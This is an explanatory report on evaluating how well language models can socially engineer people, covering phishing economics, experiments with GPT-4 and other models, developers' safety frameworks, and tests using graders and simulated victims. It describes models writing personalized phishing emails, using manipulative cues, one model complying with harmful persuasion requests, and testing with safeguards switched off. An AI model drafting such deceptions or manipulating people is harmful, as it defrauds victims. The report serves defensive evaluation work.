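# Testing how well language models can socially engineer people, and tracking attack costs as an early warning of misuse

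## Social engineering, language models and why cost matters

Social engineering is the practice of deceiving or pressuring people into actions that harm them or their organization, such as handing over a password, approving a payment or opening a file that lets an intruder into a company's network. It exploits people's trust rather than software, which most other attacks target, and is often the first step in an attack that later becomes technical. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write the messages and hold the conversations that social engineering relies on. Evaluators therefore study how well the models do this and how much cheaper they make it.

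### The main forms

In phishing, an attacker sends much the same deceptive message to thousands or millions of people, such as an email that copies a bank's design and links to a false login page. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one recipient. O'Neill and Heiding's *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape* (2025) describes how Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, does this to Western foreign policy experts. Business email compromise exploits authority inside a firm, with an email that imitates the chief executive and tells an employee to wire funds. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) lists this among the schemes the FBI expects AI to help. Phone fraud relies on a voice, such as that of a caller who pretends to be an official, and OECD's *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic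 Impersonations in 2026* (2026) records scammers using AI to do this. In the slowest scams, which build trust over a long period, the scammer befriends or courts the victim, then talks them into a false investment. ASIS International describes many investment frauds as long-term cons of this sort.

Some forms of social engineering cost victims much more than others. For 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $8.6 billion in losses to investment fraud, $3 billion to business email compromise and $929 million to confidence and romance scams. Phishing drew more complaints than any other cybercrime that year, according to CyberScoop, but it is not among IC3's ten costliest types. This is probably partly because clicking a link in a phishing email is often only the first step toward a loss, and the theft that follows is counted under another category.

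### Reach against tailoring

For most of the internet's history, an attacker had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each of them. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research analyzed this trade-off in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). Some attacks cost almost the same however many people they reach. Threatpost's report on a talk by Herley, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, gives the example that, once the equipment is in place, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million. Other attacks take effort for each person attacked, so they reach far fewer people. An attacker who tailors must therefore find victims worth much more than the average. Few people are worth that much, so tailored attacks on nearly everyone else are a bad investment. Herley offered this as an explanation for why only a small fraction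 of the many internet users who neglect basic security seem to suffer for it each year. If he is right, part of the public's safety comes from the labor cost of tailoring attacks, and that safety would shrink if the cost fell.

Cisco's *Email Attacks* (2011) compared two typical campaigns. The mass campaign sent a million messages for $2,000 and caught eight victims worth $2,000 each. The spear phishing campaign sent a thousand messages for $10,000 and caught two victims worth $80,000 each. Each message cost a fifth of a cent in the mass campaign and $10 in the spear phishing campaign (own calculation). At $2,000 a victim, the spear phishing campaign would have brought in only $4,000, and it needed $5,000 a victim to break even (own calculation). Cisco sells email security, the campaigns are illustrative, and its "spearphishing" includes messages written for a group with something in common,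 not just for one person. Even so, the comparison shows that tailored messages cost more to send and need more valuable victims to be profitable.

Much of the expense was skilled time. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) timed themselves researching people and writing tailored emails by hand. They took about 34 minutes per target, including over 23 minutes of research, but they timed only four targets, so the figure is rough. Attackers have spent far more on valuable targets. O'Neill and Heiding mention North Korean hackers who hired an actor to hold a fake job interview in Spanish to get one employee of a cash machine network to install malicious software.

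### What language models change

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) predicted the change in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with spear phishing as their main example. They argued that if software can do the research and writing, more people can afford to run such attacks, existing attackers can run many more, and it becomes profitable to attack people who were previously not worth the trouble. Attackers would also no longer need to speak the victim's language.

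Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes per target to do this process manually. Automating it cost them roughly four cents per email in fees to the model providers. For a thousand targets, the manual process would take about 567 hours of skilled work, or some fourteen working weeks, while the automated one would cost about $40 in fees (own calculation).

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, made the argument for cyberattacks in general. An attacker, in their words, can "go deep, or go wide, but not both", and they expect language models to allow both. Their model of a criminal's accounts is very simple:

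value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of preparing it

Language models make things up, which rules them out of some safety-critical work but hardly matters in crime. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model invented something, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the value.

Lowering the cost of conversation could matter as much as lowering the cost of writing. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, pointed out that attackers have false positives too, meaning people they work on who yield nothing. When a human scammer writes every reply, each false positive takes hours. If a model writes the replies, the scammer loses little time on each one and can pursue people who look much less promising.

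How far automation removes the trade-off between quality and economy is less certain than some of these authors suggest. O'Neill and Heiding write that it may end the trade-off by cutting the cost of spear phishing by up to 99 percent, but that is an upper figure for large campaigns. Attackers also pay for more than research and writing. Cisco's list of expenses included address lists, rented networks of hijacked computers, malware, websites and a system for processing the proceeds, and a language model does not obviously make all of those cheaper. The trade-off weakens in proportion to labour's share of the total cost, which differs between forms of social engineering and has to be measured.

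### Two studies from 2023

*Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) gives an early estimate of the cost of writing phishing messages with a language model. Working alone and without formal training in cybersecurity, Hazell used OpenAI's models to turn public biographies into individual messages aimed at more than 600 British members of Parliament. Each message cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4, and the main steps took a few hours. Hazell sent none of the messages, so the study has no success rate. Only Hazell judged whether they would convince anyone, and conceded that parts of them read as exaggerated or contrived.

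In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) did send their emails, to 112 people recruited around a university. They randomly assigned each participant to receive an ordinary phishing email taken from the internet, an email written by GPT-4, an email written by hand using the V-Triad (a published set of rules for making deceptive messages believable), or an email written using both GPT-4 and the V-Triad. The click rate below is the share of recipients who opened the link. The lower figure counts everyone in the group, and the upper figure excludes people who gave no sign of reading their mail. The times are the researchers' own estimates for preparing a campaign against all 112 people.

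| Email | Click rate | Estimated preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 19–28% | 15 minutes |
| GPT-4 alone | 30–44% | 5 minutes |
| V-Triad, by hand | 69–79% | 590 minutes |
| GPT-4 with the V-Triad | 43–81% | 127 minutes |

Each group had about 28 people, so a single click moves the lower figure by more than three percentage points (own calculation). The participants had signed up, in return for a gift card, for what they thought was a study of marketing emails, and the test emails also offered a gift card. Ordinary office workers would presumably click less. Everyone in a group got essentially the same email, so the study compared ways of writing to a group and did not test spear phishing in the strict sense. The team tested that in a 2024 experiment, in which fully automated emails drew as many clicks as those written by human experts.

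### Why one measurement is not enough

GPT-4 alone had a much lower click rate than the human method but was more than a hundred times faster (own calculation). An evaluator who measured only clicks in 2023 would have reported that skilled people were still well ahead and that there was little to worry about. One who measured only time would have reported that the cost of phishing had collapsed. Both reports would have been accurate, but neither evaluator would have known whether an attacker was better off.

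Cost helps determine which attacks happen, because criminals who want money need to expect a profit. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, also from Microsoft, centrally argues that many technically possible attacks are never profitable. A test score alone can therefore exaggerate a danger, but it can also hide one. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, a small model, picked out secrets in a set of emails more precisely than the original GPT-4 had at launch, at a hundredth of the price. If the two models had scored the same, their scores would not have shown that the attack had become cheaper.

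*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls "cost collapse" the primary cyber risk from advanced AI. Complex attacks have been limited to a few well-resourced groups because some stages, including sophisticated social engineering, took time, money or rare skill. Automation could remove that barrier. But cost should be considered together with success rate, because a message that costs a hundredth of a cent is no threat if it fools nobody. Dividing total spending by the number of successful attacks combines the two into a cost per success.

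### Capability, baseline and uplift

Tests of this kind are capability evaluations, which establish what a model can do when someone deliberately tries to draw out the ability, rather than what it does by default. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes evaluations of dangerous capabilities from evaluations of a model's propensity to use them for harm. When a model refuses a plainly worded request, we learn something about its training, but very little about how well it would write if a determined person got past the refusal.

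An evaluator can interpret a model's result only by comparing it with a baseline, usually a generic message or the work of a human expert. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4's emails did better than the generic email but worse than those written with the human method, so someone could accurately say either that GPT-4 improves phishing or that it falls short of a skilled phisher.

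Uplift here means how much better or more cheaply an attacker does with the model than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label, partly because it presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always show. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. This distinction suits social engineering well. An email no better than an expert's, but produced at a thousandth of the cost, is throughput uplift, and its effect on the people who receive it may be just as bad.

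The standard way to measure uplift is a controlled trial in which one group has the model and another does not. A clean comparison is hard to get. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now have AI built in, and that participants in the group without a model may use one at home after hours. Phishing experiments have a further complication because the participants are the recipients of the emails, not the attackers. These experiments show that one email fools more people than another, but researchers can only infer whether a real criminal, with their own skills and habits, would gain as much from the model.

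### What an early-warning signal has to do

An early-warning signal is a measurement that changes before the harm occurs and that somebody has agreed to act on. Loss statistics fail the first condition because they count money already lost. The FBI first counted AI-related scams separately in its report for 2025, published in April 2026, which recorded 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). The count is probably low, since a well-written email gives its victim little reason to suspect a machine. Measurements of attack success and cost can change sooner, because evaluators can test a new model the week it comes out, while criminals still need to build something with it. Many evaluations fail the second condition. Rodriguez and colleagues observe that defenders can't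 tell from a high score on a hacking exercise what to buy or change. A signal has to lead to an action, such as a company confirming payment requests by phone, a mail provider tightening its filters, or a developer holding a model back. That requires a numerical threshold set beforehand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer's framework that set its threshold for weapons risks at "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift is material, which leaves the developer free to decide after the test that the result falls short.

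## Choosing what to test and which decision it serves

An evaluation of social engineering can help a developer decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add, a bank or employer, once warned, decide whether to change how it checks payments and logins, and a regulator decide whether to change a rule. Each decision requires different evidence, so an evaluator should pick the decision before designing the test.

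A release decision depends on how much the new model adds to what criminals can already get. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if other public models are about as capable and have few protections, the added risk from releasing one more is probably low. A test for this decision therefore needs the best publicly available model as one of its baselines. But if each developer justifies a release by citing the others' models, attacks can become steadily cheaper without any single release counting as a large step. A second, fixed baseline, such as a message written without AI, guards against this.

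A developer deciding on safeguards needs to test the same attack with the safeguards on and off. Banks and employers care less about which model wrote a message than about who falls for it, through which channel, and when someone could still stop the attack. Regulators need results they can compare across developers and years, so a simple, repeatable test suits them better than the most ambitious one.

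Some wrong decisions also do more damage than others. A bank can add a warning to its payment page this week and remove it next month, so one decent field test may be enough to justify adding it. Holding back a model is expensive, so a developer will reasonably want to see the result repeated first.

### What developers and regulators track

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for, originally tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. At that time the company said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). It removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves persuasion to OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning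 and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still mentions social engineering briefly, under "long-range autonomy". This is the ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". OpenAI studies long-range autonomy as a research category but has set no capability threshold for it. On this reading, a model that talks an employee into letting an intruder onto a network could be relevant to the framework as part of a cyberattack, but one that talks a pensioner out of their savings would not be.

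The framework was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had promised to revise the framework, but the plans described in the paper concern monitoring, alignment and security.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it defines a "critical capability level", the point at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Under the April 2026 version of its framework, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" through its interactions with people in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably result beyond what would occur in a world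 without generative AI. Google also sets an alert threshold, meant to give notice before a model reaches the critical level, and describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

This wording fits conversation better than email, because someone who receives a phishing email never interacts with the model that wrote it. Google's April version also added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm, though the company has so far defined it only for other risks. A model that made ordinary fraud much cheaper might therefore reach neither level.

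Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 2026, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research. None of these is about defrauding people. Anthropic addresses less than catastrophic concerns through its usage policy and societal impacts research, and handles legal requirements in separate documents.

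European rules leave developers less choice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers must always assess, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A provider that finds the risk unacceptable must reduce it and assess it again. The code also calls for a scenario for each risk and open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance with the AI Act. GGI's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic among the signatories and dates full enforcement of the Act from August 2026. Anthropic has therefore agreed to assess harmful manipulation, although its own scaling policy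 sets no threshold for that risk.

A duty to assess manipulation leaves open what to measure. An example framework from METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, defines risk tiers for each of the code's four categories, based on what the model can do. Someone still has to link tiers like these to test results. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no clear mapping between one developer's thresholds and any specific test.

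### Whether developers should track it

OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Social engineering falls short on severity, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Americans reported about $17 billion in losses to cyber fraud for 2025. To reach even $200 billion, that total would have to grow almost twelvefold, and the $893 million that the FBI tied to AI would have to grow more than two hundredfold (own calculations). These figures cover only losses reported to one American agency, so the real gap is smaller, but it is still wide.

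Fraud can also be partly remedied, because banks can delay payments and employers can change their procedures. Similarly, Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach its manipulation level, arguing that the harm would build up relatively slowly and that society has ways of defending itself.

The other criteria favor tracking. An outcome counts as net new if nobody could have achieved it with the tools of 2021 at the same scale, with the same kind of attacker or "for that cost". Automated spear phishing, at roughly four cents a message, arguably qualifies on cost alone. Social engineering is also unusually easy to measure. Thousands of companies already send their own staff fake phishing emails, whereas nobody can run a realistic trial of a biological attack.

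On balance, fraud is worth measuring, even though the severity criterion is a fair reason not to halt a model's development over it. Google's argument assumes that defenses will adapt in time, and somebody has to check whether they do. A successful deception can also enable a cyberattack far more damaging than the deception itself, so every framework that tracks cyberattacks has a reason to track deception too.

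### What developers measure

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats harmful manipulation as one of four main risk domains, alongside weapons, cybersecurity and AI research. In September 2025, a company representative told Axios that Google's new tests for this risk included human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) later described the method. Researchers record each participant's attitude on a topic, then randomly assign them to a model explicitly steered to manipulate, a model steered less explicitly, or a comparison without AI. Afterward they record the attitude again and give the participant a chance to act on it. They separately measure whether the model changes people's minds or behavior (efficacy) and how readily it resorts to manipulation (propensity).

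Models can differ sharply in their willingness to produce harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested propensity rather than capability by asking models to argue for harmful positions, including on radicalization. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without being jailbroken.

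OpenAI publishes its Preparedness findings with each frontier release, but since April 2025 those findings have not had to cover persuasion. Neither Google's attitude studies nor the compliance tests measure how many people would give an attacker their password, or how much each password would cost the attacker, so an evaluator who needs those figures has to design a different test.

### Attacker, victim and channel

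A novice attacker is the natural choice if the worry is that more people will be able to commit fraud, as in Hazell's study. But a novice may fail at a step the model does little to help with, such as collecting the stolen money, and a test that ends with the message would miss that failure.

An organized fraud group already has address lists, websites and ways to move money, so a model mainly saves it labor. Such a group is probably the best default attacker to simulate for decisions about public losses, because it can turn cheaper messages into more thefts almost at once. State hackers need less help with skill and can spend months on one person. Testing their methods takes well-defended targets and a lot of expert time, which makes sense for decisions about network intrusion but little sense for decisions about consumer fraud.

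The choice of victim can affect the result more than the choice of model. *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, by Pistachio, which sells phishing training, compared departments that had received tests of nearly the same difficulty. Over a year, the share of people who clicked at least once ranged from 26 percent in one department to 41 percent in another. Even among IT staff, 29 percent clicked at least once. If an evaluator tested an old model on the first department and a new one on the second, the new model would appear more than 50 percent better even if the two were identical (own calculation). Randomly assigning people within each department to one model or the other avoids this.

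Employees are the easiest people to study, because an employer can authorize the test and often has a system for reporting suspicious mail. Bank customers and retired people matter more for investment fraud, which causes the largest losses, but they are harder to recruit and have no security department to turn to. Students are cheap to recruit, but a bank can learn very little about its customers from a test on students.

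Email tests cost the least and have the most existing data to compare against. But APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from an industry group that tracks phishing, reports increases in scams across phone, email and social media. The choice of channel should also depend on the defense under consideration. If a company plans to confirm payments by phone, an email test will make that plan look safe, even though the attacker's obvious next move is to imitate a voice on the phone.

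### Stage, automation and safeguards

An attack has several stages: researching the victim, writing to them, answering their replies, and turning their trust into money or access. A test of one stage is cheap and shows exactly what has improved, but it can overstate the danger because an attack succeeds only if every stage works. If a model succeeds at each of four stages 80 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds only 41 percent of the time (own calculation, assuming the stages are independent). Testing the full sequence avoids this problem but costs more, and it may be hard to tell why an attack failed. Where money allows, the evaluator can run the whole sequence and record how far each attempt got.

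The model can assist a person, work under a person's supervision, or run the attack alone. Testing it as an assistant is closest to how an existing fraud group would start, but the result depends on the person, so two evaluators with different staff will get different numbers. Testing it alone removes that variation and is easy to repeat on the next model, but underestimates an attacker who is willing to spend a few minutes improving each message. In the 2023 experiment by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, GPT-4 drew more clicks when people combined it with the V-Triad rules.

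Testing a model with its safeguards off measures its capability, which matters if criminals might steal the model or if the developer plans to publish its weights, the files that anyone could then run and modify. Testing with safeguards on shows what a paying customer could do. Google first assesses the risk without safeguards, then the risk that remains with them. It also warns that attackers may work far harder than evaluators to draw out an ability. Evaluators who test with safeguards on should record the time and money spent getting past them, because a safeguard that delays an attacker by an hour per message removes most of the savings from automation, while one that causes a single hour's delay makes little difference to a large campaign.

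### The ladder of outcomes

An attack can stop at any of several points, and an evaluator has to decide which one counts as success.

| Outcome | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The person finds the message credible | Whether they would act on it |
| Click | The person acted on the message | Whether they would have given anything away |
| Credentials entered | The attacker has a password to try | Whether a second login check would stop them |
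| Payment made | Money has left the account | Whether the bank can recover it |
| Attack reported | Defenders know about the attack | Whether they learned in time to protect others |

Unlike the other outcomes, a report counts against the attack, but the same person can produce both, by clicking, having second thoughts and then reporting the email. *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues) treats recognizing a suspicious email and reporting it as separate things to test.

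Far fewer people submit a password in phishing tests than click. Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) gives figures from the security company Fortra for 14 million recipients of simulated phishing. Of these, 5.42 percent clicked, 1.99 percent submitted a password and 10.5 percent reported the email. Roughly 37 percent of those who clicked went on to submit a password (own calculation).

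Rare outcomes require larger tests, which helps explain why so many studies measure nothing beyond clicks. If a new model raised the success rate by half from Fortra's figures, an evaluator would need about 1,350 recipients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change in clicks, and about 3,850 to detect it in passwords entered (own calculation, at the 5 percent significance level). Payments would be rarer still, and no field test can let people lose real money. For most decisions about phishing, the best compromise is to measure how many people enter their passwords, because that outcome is close to the harm and still common enough to measure.

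### Why clicks alone mislead

Pistachio's data show how far the outcomes can diverge. Between June 2025 and May 2026, the company sent 2,473,158 simulated phishing emails to staff at 1,288 organizations. Its findings come from the 648 organizations with a complete year of records, which had 123,692 users. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* that the analysis of change over time used 354,962 of the simulations, about a seventh of the total (own calculation).

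Clicks rose during the first six months of training, but the tests had also become more frequent and harder. Users received an average of 3.5 tests at the six-month stage, against 2.6 at three months, and half were in the hardest category. A manager who looked only at clicks would have missed this and concluded that the program was making things worse. An evaluator comparing language models could make the same mistake if the test messages or the recipients change between models.

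From the six-month stage to the twelve-month stage, clicks fell by 27 percent, password submissions by 41 percent and reports by 19 percent. The click figure understates the improvement against password theft and does not show that security teams were also receiving fewer warnings. Reports per click still rose, from 1.3 at three months to 1.8 at twelve. The percentages imply a ratio of about 1.6 at six months (own calculation), so more than half of the gain came between three and six months, while the click rate was rising.

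These changes are less reliable than the size of the data set suggests. The groups measured at each stage overlap but are not identical. Users also received fewer tests at twelve months (2.8) than at six (3.5). If the percentages count events per person rather than per email, this alone would lower all of them by 20 percent. Clicks per email would then have dropped by only about 9 percent, and reports per email would hardly have changed (own calculation). Pistachio also sells the training whose effects it describes.

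Similar ratios can support opposite conclusions. In Fortra's data, users reported emails about 1.9 times as often as they clicked them (own calculation), slightly more than in Pistachio's final stage. Campus Technology presents Fortra's reporting rate as a persistent weakness, while Pistachio presents its ratio as a sign of resilience. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding before the test what ratio would count as good.

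The share of people who click also depends on the period measured. At a click rate of 5.42 percent per email, about 30 percent of people would click at least once after six or seven emails (own calculation, assuming that each email has an independent chance). The same workforce can therefore be reported as having a click rate of 5 percent or 30 percent, so a result means little without the number of messages each person received.

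### An example specification

The specification below is for a developer deciding, before release, whether a new model needs stricter limits on writing personalized email. The attacker is a fraud group because it could exploit cheaper messages fastest. The main outcome is whether the target gives up a password, because a click would be too weak a reason to delay a product. The threshold values are invented for illustration.

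| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Decision | Add stricter limits on bulk personalized email before release, or release as planned |
| Who decides | The developer's release committee, which agrees to the threshold before the test |
| Attacker | A small fraud group with address lists and websites but no skilled writers |
| Victims | Office staff from all departments of companies with 50 to 500 employees, with the employers' permission |
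| Channel | Email, one test message per person |
| Stages | From research on the recipient to password entry, with no payment |
| Automation | The model does the research and writing, and a person approves each message for safety without improving it |
| Safeguards | Off in the main test; a separate run with them on, without real recipients, records refusals and the staff time spent |
| Baselines | A generic phishing message, a human expert's message and the best publicly available model |
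| Assignment | Random within each department |
| Main outcome | Share of delivered messages that lead someone to start entering a password, on a page that stores nothing they type |
| Other outcomes | Click rate, share of messages reported, and time until the first report in each company |
| Cost | Model fees, staff time and sending costs, divided by the number of password entries |
| Size | About 3,900 recipients in each of four groups, and more if colleagues are likely to warn each other |
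| Warning threshold | Stricter limits if the cost per password entry is below half that of the best public model, or below a tenth of the human expert's |
| Outside the test | Phone calls, long-running scams, state attackers, and what a thief does after logging in |

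## Tests that need no real recipients

The specification above calls for about 15,600 recipients (own calculation), which few evaluators could arrange for every new model. Cheaper tests don't need real recipients. From least to most realistic, a second model can grade the messages, a model can play the victim in a conversation, or volunteers can rate messages they know to be tests. None of these tests shows whether a deceived person would act, so their value depends on how well their results predict it.

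### A model that grades messages

The evaluator writes a fixed set of tasks, each with an invented recipient, and has every model write several messages per task. A second model, the grader, scores each message against a written rubric, for example by rating how plausible its request is from 0 to 10. The evaluator then compares each model's average score with the baseline averages. Grading a thousand messages costs little, so this is the easiest test to repeat with every release.

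Researchers need to check a grader against human judgments before relying on it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used a grader to look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, in conversations between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and study participants. They tested the grader against 5,401 human annotations of 499 model responses. They then applied it only to conversations about public policy, the one subject on which they had validated it.

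Even an accurate count of manipulative cues may not measure how well a model persuades people. Gemini used at least one such cue in 30.3 percent of its responses when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when given only a hidden goal. Yet in the policy experiments, the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people's beliefs or actions. Appeals to fear and guilt, two of the most common cues, were associated with less change in belief. These correlations are tentative because the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. Still, a rubric that rewards manipulative cues could rank a less persuasive model above a more persuasive one.

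Graders may also favor writing that resembles their own. Sakhawat and Sadab (2026), in *AREG*, list this among the limits of their study, in which one model judged every result. An evaluator can measure the bias by having two models, A and B, grade both their own messages and each other's:

combined bias = (A's score for its own messages − A's score for B's) − (B's score for A's messages − B's score for its own)

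A real difference in quality affects both brackets equally and cancels out. Suppose A gives its own messages 7.5 and B's 6.5, while B gives A's messages 6.8 and its own 7.2. The combined bias in these invented scores is 1.4 points, which is larger than the gap between the two models in either grader's scores. The formula does not show which grader is biased, but a sample of human ratings can. It is simpler to use graders from developers whose models are not in the test, and to hide which model wrote each message.

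### A simulated target

In a simulated conversation, one model attacks, another plays the victim, and a judge decides whether the victim gave in. The score is the share of conversations in which the attack succeeds, or the amount the victim gives up. This tests how the attacking model handles replies, which grading single messages cannot do.

Sakhawat and Sadab's Adversarial Resource Extraction Game (AREG) measures how much money one model can persuade another to hand over. The victim starts with $100 in imaginary lottery winnings and tries to keep it. The attacker, playing a salesperson or fundraiser, has ten turns to get as much of it as possible. A third model counts only explicit, immediate handovers, not promises or conditional offers. In January 2026, eight models played each other five times in each role, for a total of 280 games. Each model then received separate ratings for persuading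 and resisting, calculated with a version of the Elo system from chess.

The two ratings correlated only weakly, at 0.33, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at persuading and GPT-5.2 first at resisting, but each ranked fifth at the other ability. Eight models are too few to support Sakhawat and Sadab's conclusion that the two abilities vary largely independently. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8 (own calculation), so the true correlation could be strong. Ranking the models by the average amount they took and lost, instead of by Elo, also raises the correlation to between 0.5 and 0.6 (own calculation from the head-to-head results). Evaluators should therefore test both abilities without assuming that they are unrelated.

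The counts seem reliable, since a manual check of 45 games found no errors. But the judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, was also one of the eight players, which evaluators should avoid. Donations made up 93.8 percent of the successful extractions, and Sakhawat and Sadab warn that models may behave differently in phishing or fraud.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated fraud more realistically in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*. They generated 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese, pairing each of eight attacker models with each of eight victims. The scenarios covered ten types of fraud described by China's Ministry of Public Security, including romance scams and false investments. Conversations lasted at most ten turns and used placeholders for account numbers and links. The attacker model reported the outcome, and two people then checked every conversation.

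The scam succeeded in 4.1 percent of the Chinese conversations and 5.4 percent of the English ones. The victim recognized it in 37.9 percent of the Chinese conversations and 32.6 percent of the English ones. The rest reached no clear result or broke down. Yuan and colleagues caution against reading the success rates as estimates of how well scams work on people.

The choice of victim model greatly affects these results. In English, attacks succeeded 16.5 percent of the time against Qwen-Max and 0.8 percent against DeepSeek-R1. In AREG, the average loss ranged from about $4 for GPT-5.2 to $37 for Mixtral 8x7B. As with human recipients, testers should therefore keep the victim model's version and instructions fixed between rounds. They should also run a second victim model alongside it in case the provider withdraws the first.

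It is also doubtful that any of these simulated victims behaves like a person. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, had twelve models play the participants in 15 published studies and scored how closely the results matched the originals. The models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. These scores overstate the models' realism, because on the tests of behavior a simulation in which the experimental change had no effect would score 50, and the median score was 51.5. Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-4.1 averaged 50 and the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini 61, so upgrading a simulated target may make it less realistic.

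Simulated people can also be too alike. When their descriptions emphasized protecting privacy, 754 of 759 simulated participants gave the same answer to one question about shredding personal documents. A thousand conversations with one victim model therefore give a precise estimate of how that model behaves, but not of how a thousand different people would.

A simulated target can also change how the attacker behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative cues more often with simulated users than with real ones. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) describes a system that refines phishing messages against a model playing the victim, and acknowledges that their effect on real people is uncertain. Messages refined this way may exploit quirks of the simulated victim that people do not share. Short simulations also miss scams that depend on months of trust. In AREG,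 57.5 percent of the handovers came in the first three turns.

The problem of realism largely disappears when the intended victim is an AI agent, such as one that makes payments for its owner. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) measures the actions such agents take and the money they lose, rather than what they say. This is a stricter standard than that of Yuan and colleagues, who could count a victim's agreement to make a deposit as a success.

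### Volunteers who know it is a test

Participants read the messages in a survey, rate how convincing they are, and say what they would do. The score is the average rating or the share who say they would open the link. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues paid 180 working adults in the United States $5 each, a total of $900 (own calculation, excluding the recruitment platform's fees).

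Each participant supplied details about their job, and GPT-4o used those details to write eight phishing emails, two at each of four levels of personalization. The participants knew the emails were simulated. They rated each one from 0 to 100 and chose whether to open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. This produced 1,436 valid ratings.

| Information given to the model | Average rating | Would open the link |
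|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the most personalized emails clearly increased the share of people who would open the link, compared with the least personalized. People said they would report about 25 percent of the least personalized emails and 16 percent of the most personalized (own calculation). If employees behaved the same way at work, security teams would also get fewer warnings about more personalized emails.

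Francia and colleagues say their survey can compare the four levels but cannot estimate real clicks. The participants were a convenience sample, saw no legitimate emails to compare with, and could not choose to ignore a message. They said they would open the link in 36.9 percent of cases, nearly seven times the 5.42 percent click rate in Fortra's simulated phishing (own calculation). The people and messages differed between the two, so an evaluator cannot estimate real clicks by dividing survey results by seven. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on phishing written by language models, also finds limited evidence linking people's judgments to their behavior.

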